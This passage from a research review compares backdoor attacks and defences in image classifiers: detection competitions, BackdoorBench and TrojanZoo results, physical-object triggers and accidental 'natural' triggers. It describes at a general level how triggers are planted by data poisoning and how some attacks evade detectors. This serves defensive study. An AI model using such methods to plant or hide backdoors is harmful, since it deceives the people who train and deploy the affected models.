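The winners of the detection track and the final round used weight analysis. Exness computed simple statistics for each layer and trained a separate model on them, and IUB fed the weights themselves to a deep network. Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising, because a network has far more weights than an image has pixels. They took it as a sign that it may be difficult to plant a backdoor without greatly affecting the weights.

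Most winning teams used a different method for each collection of images. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, later tried one method on all four collections, the logistic regression on selected weights that TrojAI teams also used. Only the training networks had public labels, so Huster and colleagues repeatedly held back 10% of those networks for testing.

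| Images | ROC-AUC, weights in original order | ROC-AUC, weights sorted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |

With sorting, a simple linear method came fairly close to the winners even though the organisers had designed the backdoors to be hard to detect. The method generally needed about 50 training networks to work well.

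Huster and colleagues also ran the test on clothing classifiers with checkerboard and watermark triggers, which resemble the two kinds of trigger in the challenge. The checkerboard keeps the total change to the image small, as a small patch does, while the watermark keeps the change to each pixel small, as a faint blend does. With sorted weights, detectors that had seen only the checkerboard scored 0.99 and 1.00 on the watermark, depending on the network. Detectors that had seen only the watermark scored 0.97 and 0.83 on the checkerboard. For this method, then, training on the more patch-like trigger worked better, the reverse of what critics of patch benchmarks would expect.

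The method still depends heavily on its training examples. Its main version scored between 0.89 and 1.00 on five TrojAI rounds but only 0.52 on Round 13, where the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. In the detection track of the 2022 challenge, the training and test networks came from the same training procedure and had the same kinds of trigger, so the near-perfect scores don't show how the detectors would have handled a new kind of trigger.

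### Patches, styles and objects in one network

The 2022 challenge was mostly about detecting whether a network had a backdoor. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether interpretability tools, which are meant to show people how a network reaches its answers, could reveal what the trigger was. Everyone knew that the network had backdoors. The tools were also given each backdoor's target label and, if the backdoor worked on only one class of image, that class too.

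Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Four of the triggers were patches: a smiley face, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Each was 64 pixels square and covered about 8% of the image. It appeared at a random position in 1 of every 3,000 training images. Casper and colleagues varied the colours, added noise and blurred the edges so the network couldn't simply learn to react to a sharp border.

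Another four were style triggers, in which an algorithm redraws the whole photograph in the textures of another picture, such as elephant skin or wood grain. These also went into 1 of every 3,000 images.

The remaining four were natural-feature triggers: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut. Casper and colleagues used an existing object detector to find photographs that contained each object, and changed only their labels. They relabelled about 1 in 1,500 images for each trigger.

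The patches and styles make an unusually fair comparison. They are in the same network and had the same poisoning rate, and each type has two triggers that work on every class and two that work on only one. Their average ASR is also nearly equal, at 95% for patches and 94% for styles. The natural-feature triggers are much weaker, averaging 37%.

Nine tools then tried to reconstruct each trigger. For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its pictures per trigger and chose the true trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the pictures from all nine tools together.

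Averaged over the nine tools, people picked the right answer 33% of the time for patches, 14% for styles and 40% for natural features. With the pictures from all nine tools together, the figures were 58%, 8% and 81%. Over all 12 triggers, people were right 47% of the time with the best single tool and 49% with all nine combined.

For this task, patches were easier than a whole-image trigger of equal strength. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because with the tools combined, the four styles took the last four places among the 12 triggers, which would happen in only one of 495 random orderings. But natural features were at least as easy as patches despite their much lower ASR, so patches weren't the only easy kind of trigger. Unlike wood grain, a patch of a strawberry and a real sandwich are both objects that people can name and that occupy one part of the picture.

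The comparison between patches and natural features is less reliable than the one between patches and styles. The answer options for patches and styles were pictures, while those for natural features were words, and it may be easier to match a blurry reconstruction to the word "sandwich" than to one of eight images. Results also varied within a trigger type, with one tool scoring 1% for the fork and 100% for the sandwich.

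Casper and colleagues also tested 16 saliency tools, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer. These tools had a large advantage because they were given images that already contained the patch and only had to highlight it. Most still struggled to beat a simple edge detector, and only one did so consistently, by covering parts of the image and measuring how the answer changed. A person could have pointed to the smiley face at once, so a trigger that is obvious to people can still be hard for software that examines a network to find.

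### The 2024 competition

A competition at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, used the same network. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* (2023) contrasts this competition with the Trojan Detection Challenges because people could recognise its triggers, which included natural features. The main prize of $4,000 was for a new tool that beat the 49% mark in the same kind of survey.

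MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page lists four successful entries. Yun and colleagues won first place and set a new record. They trained an image generator to produce patches that pushed the backdoored network towards the target label, with a penalty for patches that looked like the target class. They also compared the network with a clean one to find classes that the backdoored network had begun to confuse with the target. For natural-feature triggers, they then checked whether the network assigned a generated patch to one of those classes.

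Moore and Shriver, of Carnegie Mellon University, came second with Feature Embeddings Using Diffusion, or FEUD. It works in three steps:

1. A search produces a patch that makes the network give the target label, with a penalty if the patch looks like the target class.
2. A captioning model describes the patch in words.
3. A diffusion model, which generates realistic images, redraws the patch with the caption as a guide.

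Reese and colleagues reprint FEUD's results in the TrojAI final report. A value such as 0.92 for the clownfish is the share of survey participants who picked the clownfish from the eight options, though it could easily be mistaken for a detection rate. The triggers come from the network that Casper and colleagues built, and no TrojAI round used them.

| Trigger | Type | ASR | Correct with all nine 2023 tools | Correct with FEUD |
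|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | 95.8% | 70% | 82% |
| Clownfish | Patch | 93.3% | 73% | 92% |
| Green star | Patch | 98.0% | 55% | 45% |
| Strawberry | Patch | 92.0% | 35% | 17% |
| Jaguar | Style | 98.1% | 12% | 13% |
| Elephant skin | Style | 100% | 4% | 5% |
| Jellybeans | Style | 96.0% | 7% | 27% |
| Wood grain | Style | 82.0% | 7% | 5% |
| Fork | Natural feature | 30.8% | 88% | 85% |
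| Apple | Natural feature | 38.7% | 94% | 3% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | 37.2% | 96% | 88% |
| Donut | Natural feature | 42.8% | 45% | 76% |

FEUD, the runner-up, averaged 59% on patches, 12.5% on styles (the same as guessing) and 63% on natural features. Its overall average was 45%, below the 49% mark, so only Yun and colleagues can have beaten that mark.

Reese and colleagues say FEUD struggled with triggers other than patches because its developers mainly had patches in mind. This explanation fits the results for style triggers but not for natural features, where FEUD failed badly only on the apple. People identified the apple 3% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the pictures must have steered them towards a wrong option. FEUD captioned that trigger "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands".

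Some of the captions for style triggers suggest what went wrong. The jaguar style makes the network classify images as "vizsla", a dog breed, and FEUD's caption for its reconstruction was a dog standing in the grass. The elephant skin style has ice cream as its target, and the caption was a plate of food with bananas. In both cases the search seems to have drifted towards what the target class normally looks like, despite the penalty meant to prevent this. A search is less likely to drift when a small picture of the real trigger works well.

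### The secret triggers

The network also had four secret triggers, all natural features, and contestants could use any method to identify them. They had one guess per trigger and no list of options. After the competition, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) revealed that the triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

| Entry | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses |
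|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 4 | None |
| Nicolson (TextCAVs) | 4 | None |
| Moore and colleagues (FEUD) | 3 | Basket for the carrot |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | 3 | Christmas tree for the potted plant |
| Nguyen | 1 | Barrel, white dog and boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right. Four of the five entries identified the chair, even though it had the lowest ASR of the network's triggers, at 17.6%.

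Angus Nicolson's method produces lists of words rather than pictures. It estimates how strongly the network connects a word, such as "carrot", with the target label, and compares this with the estimate for a clean network. Words that matter only to the backdoored network are suspected of describing the trigger. *TextCAVs* (2024), the paper on the method, reports that it came third in the main competition. The method did better on the secret triggers, possibly because Nicolson could keep testing new words, while survey participants saw only the lists. It needs a clean network for comparison, and a defender may not have one.

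Casper, Yun and colleagues conclude that tools can now help people find patches and natural features but that styles "remain elusive". They suggest that current tools may be bad at showing a style, or that people may be unable to recognise one from the pictures.

One older tool's results suggest that the tools are at least part of the problem. TABOR, which extends the Neural Cleanse search, normally looks for a small trigger. For the styles, Casper and colleagues let it change the whole image, and people then chose the right style 27% of the time overall and 45% of the time for jellybeans. The overall rate was the highest of the nine tools on styles, and higher than TABOR's 20% on patches.

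The Round 11 detectors in TrojAI did better on models with filter triggers, which usually change the whole image too. But they only had to judge whether a model had a backdoor, and the possible filters were known. The tools in the 2024 competition had to reconstruct an unfamiliar texture well enough for a stranger to recognise it.

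## The same defences tested on different triggers

The competitions usually introduced a new trigger together with other changes, such as more classes or a different way of training the network. Academic toolkits allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can keep the defence, images and network fixed and change only the trigger. BackdoorBench is the largest collection of results from such comparisons.

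For the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues ran 12 attacks against 16 defences, at five poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, on four networks and four image datasets. Including runs with no defence, testing every combination would give 12 × 17 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 16,320 results, and they report 11,492. Some combinations are impossible. For example, an attack that doesn't change labels can poison only images of the target class. Each class makes up 1% of the images in CIFAR-100, so such an attack can't poison 5% of them.

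### Reading the BackdoorBench scores

The main score is the ASR that remains after the defence has done its work. A low figure can mislead in two ways.

The repaired model may give triggered images a wrong label other than the attacker's. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that get the right label. In one test, a defence cut the ASR from 98.3% to 0.04%, but robust accuracy was only 44.5%.

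The defence may also ruin the model. The defence effectiveness rate (DER) allows for this:

DER = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

If either figure rises, its change counts as zero. Suppose a defence lowers the ASR from 95.0% to 1.5% and clean accuracy from 91.3% to 90.0%. The DER is (0.935 − 0.013 + 1) / 2, or 0.96. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, so one that scores slightly higher is nearly worthless. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), which tries to unlearn the training images that a network learned fastest, removed BadNets completely from one vision transformer. But it also cut the model's accuracy from 94.6% to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, so its DER was only 0.55.

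None of these scores measures model-level detection, and Wu and colleagues classify only two of the 32 defences in the 2024 version as model-level detection methods. The results are therefore mainly evidence about whether patches are easier to defend against, and only indirect evidence about whether they are easier to detect.

### Five triggers and nine defences

*Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives full results for CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training images poisoned. The table shows the remaining ASR (%) on PreAct-ResNet18, a small residual network.

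The BadNets trigger was a white 3-by-3 square in the bottom right corner. The blended trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty mixed into the image at 20% opacity. WaNet warps the image, SSBA hides a string in the image as faint noise, and the Input-aware attack uses a second network to generate a different visible pattern for each image.

| Defence | Job | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | SSBA | Input-aware |
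|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 95.0 | 99.9 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 98.3 |
| Fine-tuning | Repair | 1.5 | 96.1 | 17.1 | 74.8 | 1.7 |
| Fine-pruning | Repair | 57.1 | 99.3 | 1.1 | 83.5 | 0.0 |
| Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) | Repair | 2.1 | 97.7 | 23.0 | 77.4 | 1.7 |
| Neural Cleanse | Detect, then repair | 1.3 | 99.9 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | Repair | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
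| Activation Clustering | Filter data, retrain | 86.2 | 99.7 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 88.6 |
| Spectral Signatures | Filter data, retrain | 92.4 | 99.8 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.4 |
| ABL | Safer training | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| Decoupling-based defence (DBD) | Safer training | 1.3 | 100.0 | 6.6 | 99.5 | 8.5 |

Blended was harder than BadNets for all nine defences, though the gap was under two points for ANP and ABL. The 2024 results show the same pattern, with a high DER on BadNets under most defences and a low one on Blended in all four image datasets. Both attacks date from 2017, so the difference isn't due to Blended being newer.

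Averaged over the nine defences, the remaining ASR was 27.0% for both WaNet's warp and BadNets' patch, compared with 31.5% for Input-aware, 58.1% for SSBA and 77.3% for Blended. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that activate little on clean images, left BadNets working on 57% of triggered images and WaNet on only 1%.

A trigger's appearance does not predict these results well. WaNet and SSBA both make faint changes to the whole image that vary from picture to picture, yet their averages differ by 31 points. *SoK* suggests that the warp might be so easy to remove because it stands out in the network's internal features, even though it is hard to see in the pixels. The attacks also differ in how they train the network. WaNet and Input-aware require an attacker who controls the whole training process, whereas a BadNets attacker only needs to add images to the dataset.

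The results also help check the claims in attack papers. *WaNet* presented its trigger as one that defences couldn't find. In BackdoorBench, seven of the nine defences cut its ASR to 23% or less, compared with six for BadNets. People who invent an attack choose which defences to test it against, and if its trigger is meant to be stealthy, they have little to gain from listing the defences that stop it. People who invent defences have the opposite incentive. BackdoorBench reduces the problem by running all the methods under the same conditions, but its developers aren't neutral either, since Baoyuan Wu, its lead author, also co-wrote the papers that introduced SSBA and DBD.

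### What Neural Cleanse caught

Neural Cleanse repairs a network only if it first detects a backdoor. If the accuracy and ASR are unchanged after it runs, it must have classified the network as clean. The table shows the model-level detection results inferred this way for all eight attacks in the 2022 version, on two networks.

| Attack | Trigger | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | Caught | Caught |
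| LC | Patch, labels unchanged | Caught | Missed |
| Blended | Faint picture | Missed | Caught |
| SIG | Faint waves, labels unchanged | Missed | Missed |
| LF | Faint, smooth pattern | Caught | Caught |
| SSBA | Faint noise, varies | Caught | Missed |
| Input-aware | Visible pattern, varies | Caught | Missed |
| WaNet | Warp | Caught | Missed |

Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in three of the four networks with patch triggers and six of the 12 with other triggers. This fits the complaint, but the choice of architecture made a larger difference. Neural Cleanse detected six of eight backdoors on the residual network and three of eight on VGG-19, and its result changed for five of the eight attacks. It detected four of those, including one patch attack, only on the residual network. It detected Blended only on VGG-19, which would be hard to predict from the search formula.

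On the residual network, a search for one small, fixed pattern surprisingly caught all three triggers that vary from image to image. This is probably because the networks learned to respond to more than the exact trigger. Wu and colleagues found that a network trained on one SSBA string would probably respond to many other strings of the same length. Some fixed pattern may also set off the backdoor in a network that responds this broadly.

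These verdicts come from a single random seed. When Wu and colleagues repeated some of the tests with five seeds, they found the detection step "very unstable", so the ASR after Neural Cleanse varied between high and low. Some of the 16 verdicts might therefore change in a second run, and the difference between three in four and six in 12 could easily be due to chance.

### The poisoning rate

Two triggers can differ in strength at the same poisoning rate. The table gives the ASR without any defence, again for CIFAR-10 and the residual network.

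| Share of training images poisoned | BadNets | Blended | SSBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 56.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.5% | 50.1% | 93.3% | 35.7% |
| 1% | 74.7% | 94.9% | 73.4% |
| 5% | 88.7% | 99.6% | 94.9% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 97.9% |

With 50 poisoned images out of 50,000, the Hello Kitty picture worked more than half the time, while the white square used by BadNets hardly ever did. At that rate, a useless defence would seem to beat BadNets because there was almost no backdoor to remove. BadNets is a stronger attack than SSBA at poisoning rates of 0.5% and, narrowly, 1%, but weaker at 5% and above.

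Several defences work better when the poisoning rate is high, although we might expect more poisoning to make a backdoor harder to remove. The next table gives the remaining ASR for the Input-aware attack. The figures at 10% poisoning come from BackdoorBench, and those at 5% come from *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), which used the same images and type of network.

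| Defence | 10% poisoned | 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 93.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| NAD | 1.7% | 92.3% |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.8% | 82.3% |
| ANP | 1.6% | 13.3% |
| Activation Clustering | 88.6% | 72.6% |
| ABL | 90.2% | 84.0% |

Neural Cleanse and ANP both appear to deal with this trigger at 10%. At 5%, ANP still removes most of the backdoor but Neural Cleanse removes very little, a difference that testing only at 10% would miss. The two sets of runs are separate experiments, so small differences between them mean nothing, but a rise from 1% to 82% is too large for details of the set-up to explain.

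Wu and colleagues found the same pattern within their own runs and identified a cause. Fine-tuning trains the backdoored network a little longer on clean images. In the LC attack at 5% poisoning, the network already classified 99% of those images correctly, so fine-tuning barely changed the weights. At 10% poisoning, it classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed the weights more and disrupted the backdoor.

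ABL depends on the poisoning rate for a different reason. It sets aside the 500 training images it ranks as most suspicious and unlearns them. In the LC attack, none of those 500 images were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, and all of them were when it was 10%. LC uses a patch, so ABL can fail completely on a patch or remove it completely, depending only on how many training images the attacker poisoned.

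Other defences show the opposite trend. *SoK* averaged results on CIFAR-100 over several triggers and networks. As the poisoning rate rose from 0.5% to 20%, the ASR after Spectral Signatures rose from 41% to 95%, because a filter that misses a fixed share of poisoned images leaves more of them behind at higher rates. The ASR after Trap and Replace fell from 27% to about 18%. A benchmark's choice of poisoning rate therefore partly determines which defence performs best.

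### The same nine pixels planted in different ways

In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran five model-level detectors on eight attacks, with ten CIFAR-10 networks for each attack. Every trigger filled a 3-by-3 block, so the test covers only patches. The attacks differed mostly in how the attacker planted the backdoor. The detectors' scores are anomaly indices like that of Neural Cleanse, where a value above 2 counts as a detection.

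Neural Cleanse's average index ranged from 3.08 for BadNets to 0.04 for an attack that leaves the original network unchanged and adds an extra module to recognise the trigger. Neural Cleanse was not designed to detect this kind of attack. Among the other attacks, the lowest average was 1.66. Two of the five detectors, DeepInspect and NeuronInspect, averaged below 2 on every attack, including BadNets.

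Among the attacks, BadNets, ABE, Latent Backdoor and IMC show the effect of training most clearly. The first three use a trigger that the attacker fixes in advance, while IMC adjusts the trigger pattern and the network together. ABE trains the network so that its internal features for triggered images resemble those for clean ones, which is called latent inseparability. Latent Backdoor ties the trigger to the typical features of the target class so that the backdoor survives further training.

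The table also includes STRIP, which filters inputs to a running model. It mixes each incoming image with clean ones and flags it if the model's prediction stays unusually confident. Pang and colleagues set its false positive rate on clean images to 5%.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse index | ABS index | Triggered images STRIP caught | ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.08 | 3.02 | 7% | 10% |
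| ABE | 2.67 | 8.45 | 7% | 11% |
| Latent Backdoor | 2.12 | 2.88 | 91% | 72% |
| IMC | 1.66 | 3.15 | 99% | 73% |

Of the eight attacks, BadNets was the easiest for Neural Cleanse and nearly the hardest for Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS). STRIP flagged BadNets images only slightly more often than clean ones, but it caught almost every image from the two attacks that were hardest for Neural Cleanse. These attacks all use small patches on the same images, so trigger type can't explain the differences.

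The ABE results are a useful check on latent inseparability, which designers of stealthy attacks often aim for. ABE hid the backdoor from methods that compare features, and it lowered NeuronInspect's index from 1.28 to 0.41. But Neural Cleanse still averaged above 2, and ABS, which stimulates neurons one at a time, gave these networks far higher abnormality scores than ordinary BadNets ones.

Fine-pruning also did much better against BadNets here than in BackdoorBench, leaving an ASR of 10% instead of 57%, although the two tests used the same images, the same type of trigger and closely related networks.

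The size of the training effect is consistent with the evasion track of the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where teams defeated the detectors without changing the triggers. The poisoning rate is a similar cause, since it determines how much of the network's training involves the trigger. A detector's score on patches therefore depends on the training method and poisoning rate used to plant them.

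### Defences meant to work on any trigger

If older defences did well on patches because they assumed patches, newer ones with broader assumptions should perform more evenly across triggers. The clearest example is *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), which compares a new filter for poisoned training images with eight others on CIFAR-10. The scores below are F1 percentages, which penalise both missed poisoned images and false alarms.

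| Trigger | Average of the eight other filters | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 47 | 76 |
| SSBA | 25 | 82 |
| Input-aware | 17 | 96 |
| WaNet | 10 | 92 |

The eight filters did far better on the patch than on any other trigger, which is this section's best support for the claim that patches are easier. But one of them did better on SSBA than on BadNets, scoring 91 against 80. The new filter showed the reverse order. It caught 99.7% of the BadNets images but also flagged 6.9% of the clean ones, while on WaNet it caught 85% with almost no false alarms. On Tiny ImageNet, another image collection, it did better on the patch, scoring 99 on BadNets and 90 on Input-aware. How easy a trigger is to detect therefore depends on the filter, and can change when only the images are different.

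Newer repair methods can largely remove the backdoor left by Blended, the faint picture that defeated most older methods. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) reports a method that left an ASR of 0.7% for BadNets, 0.2% for Blended, 0.04% for WaNet and 0.1% for Input-aware, in the same setting as the nine-defence table above. Clean accuracy stayed between 90% and 94%. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) describes a way to train safely on poisoned data, with an ASR of 1.7% or less on six kinds of trigger.

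Both sets of figures come from the inventors of the methods, which can make a large difference. For SSBA, the second paper reports an ASR of 0.5% after DBD and 2.7% after NAD, while BackdoorBench reports 99.5% and 77.4% for the same defences, attack and images. The benchmark's version of DBD may not have been working properly, because its clean accuracy was only 63.5%, against 83.2% in the paper. A reader who had only the BackdoorBench table would blame the sample-specific trigger for the defences' failure.

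There is less evidence on model-level detectors. *SoK* tested Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN on ten backdoored models in each setting. BAN is a newer detector that works from the network's parameters. The three detectors generally caught the BadNets and AdvDoor attacks. AdvDoor's trigger is a calculated disturbance spread over the image, so their success wasn't limited to patches. All three missed Narcissus, even on networks where the attack worked well.

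However, Narcissus differs from BadNets in its labelling and poisoning rate as well as its trigger, and any of the three could explain the misses. It leaves every label correct, so it can use only images of the target class, and *SoK* had to run it at lower poisoning rates than the other attacks. The experiment also included only backdoored models, so it can't show whether the detectors that caught BadNets would have raised false alarms on clean ones. UNICORN was built to handle any type of trigger. This result doesn't support that it can, but ten models per setting are too few for a firm conclusion.

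The effect of the trigger also depended on the images. For handwritten digits, *SoK* found that it hardly mattered whether the attacker used a patch, a blend or a warp, and the two best defences left an ASR of about 10% to 18% on all three. On CIFAR-100 the trigger mattered a great deal, and Narcissus survived defences that almost entirely removed simpler triggers. On the full ImageNet collection, most defences either left the backdoor in place or made the model unusable, whatever the trigger. Metasift was an exception and kept the ASR at or below 0.7% for patches, blends and warps.

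*SoK* concludes that simple triggers confined to one region are easier to detect, but in its own results, the defence Incompatibility Clustering left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

### How much of the variation comes from the trigger

The BackdoorBench results allow a rough estimate of this. They include 72 figures for the ASR that remained on the residual network, one for each pairing of eight attacks with nine defences. An analysis of variance attributes part of the variation in these figures to some defences being better overall, part to some triggers being harder overall, and the rest to particular pairings, such as DBD doing well on WaNet and badly on SSBA.

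| Source of the spread | All nine defences | Without the two data filters |
|---|---|---|
| Which defence | 48% | 17% |
| Which trigger | 16% | 32% |
| The particular pairing | 36% | 51% |

The second column leaves out Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which failed on every trigger and so inflate the share of the spread due to the defence. Without them, the trigger alone accounts for about a third of the spread, but most of that is unrelated to whether the trigger is a patch. Dividing the attacks into patches (BadNets and LC) and everything else explains only 5% of the spread in the first column and 11% in the second.

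Changing the network matters at least as much. The remaining ASR averaged 49% on the residual network and 73% on VGG-19, a difference of 24 points, across all eight attacks and the seven defences with usable results on both networks. The remaining ASR for BadNets was lower than the average for the other attacks by 17 points on the residual network and 12 on VGG-19. Halving the poisoning rate raised the ASR for Input-aware by 65 points after fine-tuning and by more than 80 after Neural Cleanse, but this is only one attack and probably an extreme case.

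Some of the spread is due to chance. *SoK* repeated one BadNets test ten times, changing only the random starting point, and the remaining ASR varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Most figures in the BackdoorBench tables come from a single run.

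## Physical objects and accidental triggers

In BackdoorBench, software adds every trigger to an image file. Outside the laboratory, an attacker often controls what is in front of the camera but not the resulting file. The best argument for testing detectors on patches is that such an attacker can place a patch in the scene as a physical object.

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) write in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* that digital attacks assume access to the image file, a strong assumption that limits their use in real settings.

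The patches in most benchmarks are digital too, which weakens the argument for patches. A program adds the same pattern each time, whereas a real sticker looks different depending on the light, distance and angle, so a detector that finds a digital square may still miss a real sticker.

### Worn objects in face recognition

Wenger and her co-authors tested seven wearable objects. They photographed ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, taking 535 pictures without any of the objects and 2,670 with one. For each backdoor, they labeled photos showing the chosen object as a target person and mixed them with ordinary photos, so that the poisoned photos made up a quarter of the training set. They then retrained the last layers of an existing face-recognition network, and repeated this with each volunteer as the target.

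The second column of figures comes from a harder test, in which the attacker could supply photos of only 10 of the 75 people the network had to recognise. The last two columns show how often Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor and how many triggered photos STRIP caught.

| Object | ASR | ASR, 10 of 75 people | Neural Cleanse | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 85% | 60% | 34% |
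| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 10% | 41% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 97% | 0% | 11% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 0% | 21% |
| White tape | 98% | 68% | 30% | 39% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 0% | 39% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | – | – | – |

Earrings failed as triggers because of where people wear them. The network relied mostly on the middle of the face, and when the researchers digitally moved the earrings there, the ASR rose to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered their ASR from 99% to 81%. A white square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture works well as a trigger, so this constraint may be specific to networks already trained on faces.

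Wenger and colleagues also blurred the test photos, compressed them and added noise. Sunglasses and bandanas still triggered the backdoor, even when these changes noticeably lowered the network's ordinary accuracy. In another test, they digitally added the two objects to the training photos, and the real objects then triggered the backdoor about as well as the edited ones. An attacker may therefore be able to plant a backdoor that responds to a real object using only digitally edited photos.

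Wenger and colleagues conclude that four leading defences fail against physical triggers, but three of the four also do badly against digital patches. STRIP caught a larger share of their face photos with physical triggers than of the BadNets images in TrojanZoo, where it caught 7% at the same false alarm rate. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, which look for poisoned training images, barely weakened BadNets in BackdoorBench. Their poor results on faces are therefore weak evidence about the effect of physical objects.

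The result for Neural Cleanse is more informative. Neural Cleanse detected the BadNets backdoor in both BackdoorBench networks but only about one in six of the backdoors here. It did best on the stickers and tape, which most resemble a benchmark patch, and missed every tattoo, although the tattoos are small too. The main results don't include a digital patch on the same face networks, so the high poisoning rate or the retraining method could also have contributed to the low detection rate.

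### Objects already present in photographs

Photographing volunteers is slow, so in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that could serve as triggers. They built a graph of objects in which the link between two objects shows how many photos contain both. A well-connected object, such as jeans, is a candidate trigger. For each candidate, they chose classes that rarely appear together, such as guitars and motorcycles, so that the network wouldn't confuse them. They could then poison the data just by relabelling the photos that contained the trigger.

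With a fifth of the Open Images training data poisoned, the networks classified 72% of ordinary photos correctly, compared with 79% without a backdoor. The trigger worked 68% of the time. Neural Cleanse flagged the correct target label in 16% of the networks across both collections. Spectral Signatures found 65% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

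These backdoors are much less reliable than a typical patch. Neural Cleanse searches for a change that works on more than 99% of images, so it may miss them because of their low reliability as well as their appearance.

Ashcraft and Karra (2021), in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, define this kind of trigger more formally as a pattern that the environment can produce without being altered. They trained a game-playing agent to avoid lava unless the lava squares formed a cross or a T, and it walked into the pattern in 94 of 100 tests. They expect such triggers to be harder to detect because many detectors look for anomalies, but they didn't test a detector.

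### No known attacks outside research

No one appears to have documented a real attack that used a backdoored image classifier. Reese and colleagues wrote in 2026 that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and that most public cases of model poisoning are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. Tests of TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack. Some of the models in those repositories carried malicious code, but that code did not need a hidden trigger. IARPA described the threat as "increasingly realistic" in 2024 without naming an incident.

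Such attacks may still have happened, since a detector built for polygons and filters could miss other triggers, and a successful attacker has good reason to keep quiet. But without a record of attacks, nobody knows which triggers real attackers prefer, and the case for patches as a realistic threat rests on how easy they are to use.

### How a clean model acquires a trigger

A natural trojan is a weakness that works like a backdoor in a model nobody tampered with. It arises because a classifier learns whatever separates the classes in its training data, including shortcuts. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts satellite photos by type of site. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army could then disguise a base by building a football pitch there.

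Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that a small picture of a tennis ball can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", whatever else is in the photo. They also planted a trigger deliberately by pasting hats onto training photos of cats and leaving the labels correct. Adding a hat to other photos then pushed the classifier towards "cat". A dataset could also contain unusually many cats in hats by accident, so they argue that nobody can distinguish planted triggers from natural features without assumptions about the data or the attack.

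Their own assumption is that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. If g(k) is the model's average output on images with a feature when k training images contain that feature, its strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more photo of a rare dog breed helps the model a lot with that breed, while one more photo with grass in it changes little. If a natural feature is stronger than the planted trigger, the method will flag that feature instead. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because the natural feature would be the more effective trigger. That is reasonable for someone who wants a safe model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with it.

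A patch search finds such shortcuts because it looks for any small change that produces the target label, regardless of why the change works. Liu and colleagues describe a clean model from TrojAI's Round 2 in which two classes of sign were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. The easiest way to turn one sign into the other is to draw the second symbol over the first, which takes a patch about as small as a real trigger. Neural Cleanse and Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) both flagged the model. A 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small songbird, made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of the hummingbirds as juncos.

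### How common accidental triggers are

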